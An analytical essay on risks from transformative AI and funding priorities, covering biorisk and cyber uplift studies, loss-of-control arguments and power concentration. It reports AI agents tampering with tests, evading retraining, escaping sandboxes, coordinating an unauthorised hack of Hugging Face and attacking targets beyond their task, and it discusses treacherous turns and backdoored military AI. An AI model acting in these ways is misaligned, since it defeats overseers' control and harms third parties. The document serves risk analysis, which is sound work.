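# Risks from transformative AI and what they imply for cause priorities today

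## What transformative AI is and how it became a philanthropic cause

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on an AI system's effect on the world, not on how closely it resembles a human mind. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and for years led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined the term in 2016 while explaining why his organisation would make AI one of its main priorities. His reasons and the funder's later revisions of them form an unusually full public record of how a speculative technology came to compete for funding with malaria nets and farm animal welfare.

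Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, admitted that the short definition leaves a great deal to judgement, and added a longer one. Under it, AI counts as transformative if at least one of these descriptions fits:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
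- AI systems could perform, for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself becomes the main driver.

AI could pass the tests about scientists and jobs, which concern what it can do, years before it meets the short definition, which concerns what has happened to the world. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) suggested that the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, though most of them came later, and that AI might likewise lock in a change of that size well before anyone lives through it. He added that people who heard the definition tended to think, mistakenly, of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed in business, which usually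 means something far smaller. The six measures of human empowerment and well-being that he charted changed much more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Karnofsky thought either would probably be transformative, but a system could be transformative without being either. One that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up research enough to transform the economy while lacking many ordinary human abilities. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly criticizes older terms like AGI for implying that only human-like or very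 general systems deserve much concern.

AI has not yet brought about a change on this scale, but in 2026 the head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it may do so within the next few years, citing rapid progress in capabilities and the rise of agentic coding, in which AI systems carry out long programming tasks largely on their own. Coefficient Giving also mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. The hack shows formidable skill in one domain, whereas Karnofsky's test about jobs covers most of the paid work in the world.

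### How funders compare causes

A cause is a broad problem, such as malaria, factory farming or risks from AI, to which people can direct money and work. Cause prioritisation means comparing causes to decide which should get additional money or work. Funders who do this usually estimate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By this measure, a grant with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives counts the same as one certain to save 100.

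They also ask how much good the next dollar (the "marginal dollar") would do on top of existing commitments, because donors tend to take the best opportunities first. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective at improving health. But 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* notes that governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so it is less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor.

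Around 2013 Karnofsky proposed three tests of a cause: how much is at stake (importance), how little others are doing (neglectedness) and how much progress extra effort buys (tractability). 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, later published a quantitative version in which each test is a ratio:

- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
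- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

When the three are multiplied together, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once above the line and once below it, and cancel:

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

As an invented example, suppose that solving a problem completely would add 100 million years of healthy life, that the world spends $100 million a year on it, and that doubling the spending would solve 1% of it. Importance is then one million healthy years per 1% solved, tractability is 0.01% solved per 1% more resources, and neglectedness is 0.000001% more resources per dollar. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 healthy years per dollar, or $100 per healthy year. If the world already spent $1 billion a year and doubling that still solved only 1%, each extra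 dollar would add a tenth as many healthy years.

The formula is true by definition, so disputes are about its inputs. 80,000 Hours assumes that returns normally diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of resources buys about the same amount of progress. This assumption makes problems with small existing budgets attractive, but it may fail in a very young field, where early projects make later ones possible. Neglect is also a good sign only if others stay away for bad reasons. The results also depend on how broadly a problem is defined. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole simply because it is one of the more promising parts, and a motivated analyst could exploit this.

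Tractability is usually the hardest of the three to score because it requires a guess about the future. Work by people with other goals makes it harder still. If AI companies make their systems more reliable for commercial reasons, they will already have used some of the good ideas, and doubling the money spent directly on safety will achieve less than one would expect from the size of that budget.

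### Karnofsky's case in 2016

When Open Philanthropy first looked at AI, the field was tiny. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief investigation from 2015, put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the few groups working on the problem, at about $1 million each. Elon Musk had just given $10 million to a third group, the Future of Life Institute, to pass on to researchers. Karnofsky had long been unpersuaded. He had guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and did not bother to argue, but he gave up that guess as he got to know them. In September 2016 Open Philanthropy published his account of how his views on this and related subjects had changed "fairly dramatically".

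Karnofsky began his case for the cause's importance by estimating at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He called this view moderately robust and was highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. The best survey he could find, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2014, had asked AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines able to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky gave the survey limited weight because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff.

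He relied more on long discussions with three early-career researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were compiling a list of the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. It wasn't clear that the list was long, or that anything on it required many major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error. Their combined views suggested 10% or more.

This is thin evidence for an outsider. The advisers were Karnofsky's friends, the list was unpublished, and he said he did not expect to convince readers who lacked access to the same conversations. Amodei now leads Anthropic, one of the companies building the technology. But Karnofsky's estimate was modest, and he made it with some discipline. He gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat over the same period, so 10% was not simply the number he attached to anything he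 could not rule out.

In a second essay that year, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky sorted the dangers into three classes.

He first described misuse, in which AI might speed up the development of some enormously powerful technology that authoritarians or terrorists might then obtain. He considered the potential damage "nearly limitless". He used "accidents" for what most writers now call misalignment and loss of control. In these cases, a capable system pursues the goal its designers specified, which differs slightly from the one they intended. It might, for example, tamper with the sensor that measures its reward and avoid being shut down, perhaps only after passing its tests. His rough impression was that a global catastrophe of this kind was not highly likely overall, but was perhaps likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes.

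The remaining class covered the wider effects of ordinary use, especially lost jobs and greater inequality. Karnofsky tentatively gave it less priority because he expected these harms to be less extreme, somewhat less neglected, and gradual enough to leave time to respond. The last reason is the least secure, because society would have little chance to adapt if AI took over most paid work within a few years. Karnofsky acknowledged that rapid, unexpected progress could amplify all the risks.

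He then compared the stakes with those of Open Philanthropy's work on US policy, where the best imaginable outcomes were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He argued that the stakes in AI were so much higher that they more than made up for a discount to 10%. All else being equal, work with a one-in-ten chance of being relevant has the same expected value if the stakes are ten times larger, and the stakes of a second industrial revolution would be well over ten times larger.

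Karnofsky considered a 20-year horizon urgent because philanthropy works slowly and often does the most good by supporting the gradual growth of organisations and fields. People need funding long before the technology arrives if they are to be experts by then. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have made it a focus area, but with lower priority.

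He considered the risks neglected because very little of the extensive research on AI aimed to reduce them. His biggest doubt had long been tractability, because he had believed that AI would change so much before it became transformative that technical work done in 2016 would be irrelevant. That objection is much weaker if the technology might come within 20 years, and conversations about open technical problems had convinced him that there was useful work to do whenever it arrived. He also thought early research would draw capable people into the field even if it led nowhere. Few grants were ready to make, so in 2016 he planned to commit mainly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money.

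Karnofsky set out his reservations in one list:

- The probability estimate rested on limited information and was highly debatable.
- Close advisers and the effective altruism community, from which much of the concern came, might be an echo chamber.
- Publicity could feed crude media accounts and bring on premature or harmful regulation.
- Well-funded AI laboratories might end up doing all the relevant work themselves.
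- Planning for such a distant and poorly understood technology might be futile.
- Catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy to prevent, making early work look like a waste.

The worry about an echo chamber seems the most serious, because it undermines the rest of the case. The same small circle supplied much of both the probability estimate and the judgement that there was useful work to do. Open Philanthropy tried to test its views outside that circle. It requested 35 conversations with AI researchers, seeking out sceptics in particular, and held 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. However, a few prominent researchers who it thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who agreed to talk had not spent much time on the question.

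### What the funder later revised

Nine years later, Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the 10% estimate had "felt very bold at the time" and that some of the organisation's early views on AI progress now looked accurate or even conservative. The estimate itself is hard to call accurate, because its 20-year window runs to 2036 and no single outcome can show that "at least 10%" was right. But by 2025 such a forecast no longer stood out, as users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the median date for AGI at 2033.

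Other parts of the case have held up less well. In 2016, Karnofsky thought the risks did not apply to existing systems. By 2025, Berger and Oehlsen could cite AI systems that exploited flaws in their reward signals, behaved strategically to avoid retraining, and had improved rapidly at virology. Karnofsky had also thought that government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or counterproductive at that stage. His successors saw a crucial role for governments and valued proposals to make large developers adopt safety practices, though they remained sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms.

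Their list of catastrophic threats had shifted too. Besides misuse and loss of control, it included changes to military and information systems that were too fast for institutions to handle. Social disruption, roughly the kind of danger Karnofsky had ranked last, could now count as a catastrophe in its own right.

Coefficient Giving now argues that AI laboratories will not do all the necessary safety work themselves. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen describe the reduction of catastrophic AI risk as a public good: everyone benefits, so no company has a strong enough commercial reason to pay for it, and competition rewards those who cut corners. This is a sound argument for expecting too little spending on safety, but it does not show how much a philanthropist can add. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) called such efforts "profoundly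 underfunded". The organisation was on course to commit over $1 billion to its AI safety portfolio in 2026, yet its main constraint was still staff time, as in 2016.

The concern about an echo chamber is harder to assess from the funder's own writings. In the funder's favour, it ran an essay contest to challenge its views on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly disputed them. Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* also disclaims any institutional view, because the funder's staff and grantees often disagree.

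In October 2025 Coefficient Giving renamed its programme on "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" as "Navigating Transformative AI". According to its *AI Program Update* (2025), it wanted to correct the impression that it opposed AI development, or technological progress in general, which some people had formed because its AI grants went mainly towards reducing risks. It also wanted room to fund work on the largest potential benefits, though it said its thinking there was still developing. The change was mostly in presentation. The vast majority of the grants still went towards preventing catastrophe, and the funder neither left any area nor changed how it chose between grants. The term has spread to other funders. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund.

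In his 2016 argument, Karnofsky gave a numerical estimate only for when transformative AI might arrive. He described the threats in words, gave a rough impression of how likely the worst accidents were, and did not estimate how much an extra dollar would reduce the threats. A complete case has to establish what could go wrong, how likely and how severe it would be, and when it might happen. Only then can a funder estimate what an extra dollar would change, and use that estimate to decide how much of a budget should go to AI rather than to malaria or factory farming.

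## Misuse and loss of control

Karnofsky's first two classes of danger were misuse and accidents that could end in loss of control, where people can no longer correct, limit or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. Either leads to catastrophe only if several things go wrong in sequence, so the size of the danger depends on which steps AI makes easier and which remain hard. Chin (2025) points out in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that warnings about AI catastrophe rarely spell out those steps. Chin sets a high bar for catastrophe, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order.

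### Biological weapons

Biological attacks are rare, partly because few of the people who want to commit mass murder also know how to make a pathogen. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears AI will change this by giving expert intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. The 2001 anthrax letters, one of the worst biological attacks on record, killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. According to Chin, investigators concluded that the sender had sophisticated laboratory equipment and the skill to prepare highly purified spores.

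Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* lists the steps that usually cause trouble: obtaining materials, assembling DNA, growing a live organism, stabilising it, testing it and releasing it. AI helps a good deal with planning and with learning how to obtain materials. The rest is mostly physical work, and every step has to succeed. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all succeed is below 1%.

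The same arithmetic can favour an attacker. If AI raised the chance of success at every step from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8% to 8%. If AI helped with only one step, it would rise to just 1.1%. Even at 50% per attempt, someone who could try each step three times would complete all seven 39% of the time, provided that they noticed their failures and did not run out of materials. The dispute is therefore about how many steps AI helps with, and whether it can help a beginner see what went wrong.

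AI models have outscored experts on a written virology test. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Novices who used models scored only 28%. They may have had weaker models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that beginners get much less out of an AI system than its own score implies.

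The best evidence on the laboratory steps comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants laboratory techniques or told them which materials to choose, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

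The main outcome was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The models may still have helped. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached each of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, except one. After seeing the results, the researchers built a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, and they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

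The trial also had less statistical power than its designers had hoped. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Since so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably concludes that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. A modest effect remains quite possible, and a 1.4-fold gain is the difference between 50% and 70% in the arithmetic above. But nobody has shown that such a gain would hold at every step of a real attack.

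One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had made predictions, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk. The organiser also warns that such trials may underestimate AI's effect in the world, since 40% of the participants in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and a determined attacker might learn to use the tools better. The trials may also overestimate the effect, because participants were given a stocked laboratory and their tasks were simpler than the real work.

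A later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), weakens the reassuring reading. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right DNA fragments, of whom only 12 completed the assembly task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But according to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%, not 21%.

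Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. But a novice with a 2026 model might still fail. The 29 who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest, and better advice on experimental design would not fix a contaminated dish. No one has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

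The remaining disagreement is about tacit knowledge, skill that is hard to write down and usually learned by practice. Olvera treats it as the main reason outsiders fail. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term lumps together very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They also claim that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills.

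The trial supports part of each position. Over half of the novices without AI learned to keep human cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard. Few people in either group completed the whole sequence, even with eight weeks and unlimited attempts. The claim about the simplest route matters most and is the hardest to check in public, because the evidence for it would be dangerous to publish.

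A beginner might also hand the design work to an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models as agents with specialised programs for predicting and designing proteins. Many scored around 80% at picking a suitable program for a given function. They did worse when the question was set in a realistic scenario, and they were unreliable at running the programs. Closed models, which the public can't download, often refused risky requests. Refusals offer less protection when anyone can download a model and run it without the developer's filters.

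Designs can fail in the laboratory too. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *Academics, it’s so simple. Do no harm*, notes that when researchers used AI to design a virus that infects bacteria, only 16 of the 285 genomes they built (5.6%) were viable. A well-equipped group could make hundreds of candidates and discard the failures. But testing whether a new pathogen will spread between people is far harder than testing whether a virus kills bacteria in a dish, and an AI system would have much less data from which to learn to predict that spread.

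Governments can make the materials harder to obtain, whatever AI can do. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* story listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The novice trial can't show how much such rules would help, because its participants received all the materials.

The developers' own findings raise more concern about models helping experts than about models helping novices. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. This is much weaker evidence than showing that the models do provide such help. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic went further and said that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced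 threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic was assessing its own product and had commercial reasons to conclude that the threshold had not been crossed, though it published the unwelcome findings. Independent evidence about skilled teams would be more useful than another study of beginners. In its account of the trial, METR warns that such studies will be much harder to run because it is difficult to recruit expert teams and to define success at novel research.

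### Cyberattack

A cyberattacker has to find a weakness in a target's systems, write code that exploits it, get in, move from one machine to another, and do serious damage before the defenders recover. All of this happens on computers, so AI can in principle help at every step. Chin notes that AI agents could in theory carry out an entire attack without human involvement. Failed attempts are also cheap and quick to repeat, so the need to complete many steps offers much less protection than it does in biology.

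OpenAI's assessments of its own models changed quickly in 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs before release, has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattack, the first time it had done so at a launch, and described this as a precaution. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level.

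The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides a partial check from outside the companies. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found faster progress on its cyber tasks than the trend since 2024 predicted. In September, the institute reported that it had tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they get from others, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) adds that nobody had asked for these attacks and that the targets were outside the task's scope.

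For misuse, the important point is that a model could complete the attack at all. A simulation gives only a rough idea of a model's odds of success against a real organisation, whose staff may notice an intruder and respond. The intrusions of summer 2026 are better evidence of those odds because the victims were real.

The strongest reason to doubt that cyberattacks are a catastrophic risk is that they seldom kill anyone. Chin acknowledges that people do not usually regard them as catastrophic. Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial equipment, reportedly disabled 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, which is far less harm than several million deaths. People who are more worried point to attacks on critical infrastructure, disrupted supply chains and the danger that an attack could start a wider conflict. AI could also let one group attack many targets at once, leaving nobody free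 to help with repairs.

This is plausible, but it leaves out the last step in the chain. AI gives cyberattackers a great deal of help and novice biologists only limited help, but societies have so far recovered from cyberattacks, while a biological attack could be devastating.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI released a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests and said it would restrict the full capabilities to a small group of testers. A restricted release gives defenders time, but only until a competitor or a downloadable model catches up. Organisations with old software and few technical staff, including some that run hospitals and water systems, are likely to be the last to install the fixes.

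### How people could lose control

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. The argument that people could catastrophically lose control of AI concerns systems more capable than those in use now. According to this argument, training could give a system a goal that its developers did not intend, and that goal could give it a reason to gain power or avoid shutdown. Tests could miss the problem, and the system could then do things that people cannot reverse.

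Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous number of internal parameters until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it. Its goal, if it has one, is whatever result it has come to steer towards. Having a goal in this sense does not require feelings or malice.

The score used to train an AI system is sometimes a poor measure of what its developers want. Suppose a programming agent is rewarded when software passes a set of tests. It can fix the software or tamper with the tests, and training will reinforce whichever works. Tampering with the tests is an example of what Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose.

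Better scoring would not be enough, because different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. If people always supervise an assistant in training, it will earn the same reward whether it aims to follow instructions or to avoid the supervisor's disapproval, and its behaviour will differ only when it is unsupervised.

Sceptics can fairly answer that today's models learn from a vast amount of human writing and usually understand what people mean, including what they leave unsaid. The models may also have no stable goals, only habits that vary with the situation. This is good reason to doubt that a small error in training will produce a dangerous ambition. But a system can understand an instruction and still not follow it when something else scores higher, as in the cases of exploited reward signals that Berger and Oehlsen cited. Companies also want agents that work towards a result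 for days despite obstacles, and training for persistence makes behaviour more goal-directed.

An unintended goal would be dangerous mainly if it brought the system into conflict with people, and Chin identifies two ideas behind the fear that it would. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, so greater ability would not by itself make it kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same intermediate steps are useful for many different goals. For example, a system can't finish its work if someone switches it off, and money, computing power and freedom of action help with almost any goal.

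However, a step can be useful in principle without being worth taking. An agent that has to finish a report by Friday gains little by seizing a data centre, and the attempt would probably stop it from finishing. Developers can limit an agent's time and budget and train it to accept shutdown. The argument is strongest for open-ended goals and for systems that have a good chance of taking such steps without being stopped. Still, a small goal can lead to drastic action if the system gives no weight to the rules it breaks, as happened in the intrusion into Hugging Face.

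Testing might not catch such a system before release. Grey and Segerie describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears aligned during training but shows different priorities once it is in use and capable enough to act on them. If a system recognises that it is being tested, and expects developers to change its goal if they discover it, then behaving well is the best way to protect that goal. Its test results would be the same as those of a trustworthy system. Developers also cannot safely test a system by giving it a real opportunity to seize power.

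There are good reasons to think such deception would be difficult. The system would have to keep it up through a huge number of training examples, while researchers read its written reasoning, study its internal workings and set traps for it. Current systems often misbehave openly in tests, which suggests they are not skilled at hiding. The best reply is that developers correct the faults they can see, so repeated correction removes the clumsy failures and may leave those nobody has noticed. Present evidence can't settle this, because both sides expect tests to find few well-hidden goals, whether because such goals are rare or because the tests miss them.

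The weakest step in the argument is the one from a hidden goal to a catastrophe. Chin observes that accounts of a sudden AI takeover typically leave out the physical steps and treat disaster as the default once a superintelligence exists. To draw a pathway, Chin had to borrow one from fiction, in which an AI creates biological weapons and builds drones. Real AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. One trying to make a pathogen would face the same laboratory work that most of the novices failed at, and it could not physically handle the materials itself.

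Chin draws a parallel with the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the armed forces overthrew an elected government that had little chance to respond. An AI agent might organise something similar remotely, by paying or deceiving people. The comparison shows how quickly an established system can fall, but it is limited because the Chilean plotters already had an army.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer a more convincing route, in which people give AI systems the necessary power. As the systems improve, companies and governments have more reason to use them in defence, infrastructure and other high-stakes work, and to let them act with less supervision. Eventually society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could obtain, enough access and resources to cause a disaster if something sets it off, such as an unintended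 goal or an ordinary malfunction.

If they are right, people can reduce the danger from an AI system without first working out its goals. They can keep the system out of some settings, give it only the tools a task requires, and limit what it may do without approval. But restrictions make agents less useful, so a company that adopts them may lose business to one that does not.

### What the 2026 incidents show

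Whether people lost control of AI in 2026 depends on the definition. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control to include systems operating beyond the scope their designers intended. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, reserves the term for systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

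The hack of Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

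That motive fits the first half of the argument for loss of control well. The agents had a limited objective, and breaking into another company's systems was a means of pursuing it. The motive doesn't fit a system with a lasting ambition to harm or rule people. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task and failed to confine them to it. This looks like a deviation by the standard of Stix and colleagues, since OpenAI was able to contain the agents once it knew what had happened. But OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, and a delay that long could do serious harm if the next target is a hospital or a power company.

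Anthropic's disclosure ten days later pointed to a similar failure. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. The incidents went back to April, and a malicious software package Mythos 5 had created ran on 15 systems. A model assigned to attack a practice network can damage real systems if someone leaves a route to them, whatever the model's goals. The breaches are therefore strong evidence about what the models can do and how poorly Anthropic had isolated them, but weak evidence about what the models would do elsewhere.

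GPT-6.1 Astra bears more directly on whether systems respect limits. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model publicly in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The public account does not establish how often or how far it strayed. The episode is still evidence against the strongest claims that testing will miss the problem, since the tests found a fault and the company gave up a launch because of it. It is much weaker evidence that tests would find such a fault in a system that could tell when it was being tested.

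The UK simulation supports the same conclusion, because Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked. It did so at more than four times the earlier model's rate, but that rate depends on both willingness to attack and skill. The same gap could appear if both models tried equally often and Astra was better at finishing the attack. Counting attempts as well as successes would help to separate willingness from skill.

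Evidence of a lasting hostile goal would need to show the same aim recurring in unrelated tasks, including those that had nothing to do with hacking. It would also need to show the system pursuing that aim even when doing so hurt its assigned work or after people had told it to stop. Nothing in the public accounts of these incidents meets that description. The incidents do show that agents without any such goal can cross a boundary when it keeps them from getting a good score, and that two leading developers failed to build boundaries that held.

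So far people have been able to stop the systems afterwards. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations, and OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and within days said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

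## Concentrated power, gradual loss of human influence, and war

AI systems that do exactly what their owners want could still cause a catastrophe. The plotters in Chin's Chilean example had an army behind them, and someone who controlled enough military AI would have the equivalent without needing to persuade any soldiers to join.

### Seizing power

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can stall and workers can strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those forces can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do.

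*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, describes several ways AI could remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and police with drones and robots that obey every order. A plotter could take over an existing automated force by hacking it, or by using a backdoor that an insider had planted while building it. A backdoor is especially worrying because the system could behave well until the insider gave the signal. A company with the most advanced technology might also build a new force of its own.

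AI could make a coup easier without replacing everyone the plotter would otherwise need. If a coup needs 1,000 willing people and AI can do the work of 950, the plotter has to recruit only 50, and 50 people can keep a secret far more easily than 1,000. The plotter would still have to get past courts, rival agencies and foreign governments, and no country's armed forces can yet run without soldiers.

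Forethought expects this danger to arrive before the danger of AI systems seizing power for themselves, since a takeover is easier with help from people who already hold power. The two dangers could also combine, because a plotter who relied on AI for force would have few people left to keep the AI in check, which would give a misaligned system an opportunity to seize power.

A regime that took power this way might last much longer than past dictatorships. AI surveillance could identify dissenters early, and a ruler could rely on copies of loyal AI systems instead of human supporters, who may have doubts or defect.

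A country or company could also come to dominate others without a coup. Under steady exponential growth, an economy that is one year ahead of another stays ahead by the same percentage. If the growth rate keeps rising, that percentage increases even when both economies follow the same path. For example, suppose output is proportional to 1/(T − t), so that the growth rate rises as the date t approaches T. When the lagging economy is ten years from T, an economy one year ahead of it is 11% larger. When the lagging economy is two years from T, the leader is twice as large. No real economy could follow this curve to the end, where output becomes infinite, but a small lead could matter a great deal even if the growth rate rose for only a few years.

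Better methods for making AI follow instructions do not solve this problem, and they would help a plotter if nobody had settled whose instructions count. Forethought gives the example of an AI system told to obey both the US Constitution and the President. Somebody has to decide what the system should do when an order might violate the Constitution, and how sure it must be of a violation before it refuses. These decisions are as much for lawyers and legislators as for engineers. Legislators could require several officials to approve the use of automated forces, and give courts and legislatures the right to have outside experts search military systems for hidden instructions. Such rules are easiest to pass while almost everyone would lose from a coup and nobody knows who would be in a position to lead one.

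### Losing influence without a plot

Most people could also lose their influence without anyone setting out to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work. The second reason is easy to overlook because these systems have always needed people.

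Consumers account for about 70% of US spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, a firm that kept people in charge would lose business to one that did not. Each firm's decision to replace people would make sense, but together these decisions would shrink the wages that let people influence what the economy produces. The early signs might be reassuring. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

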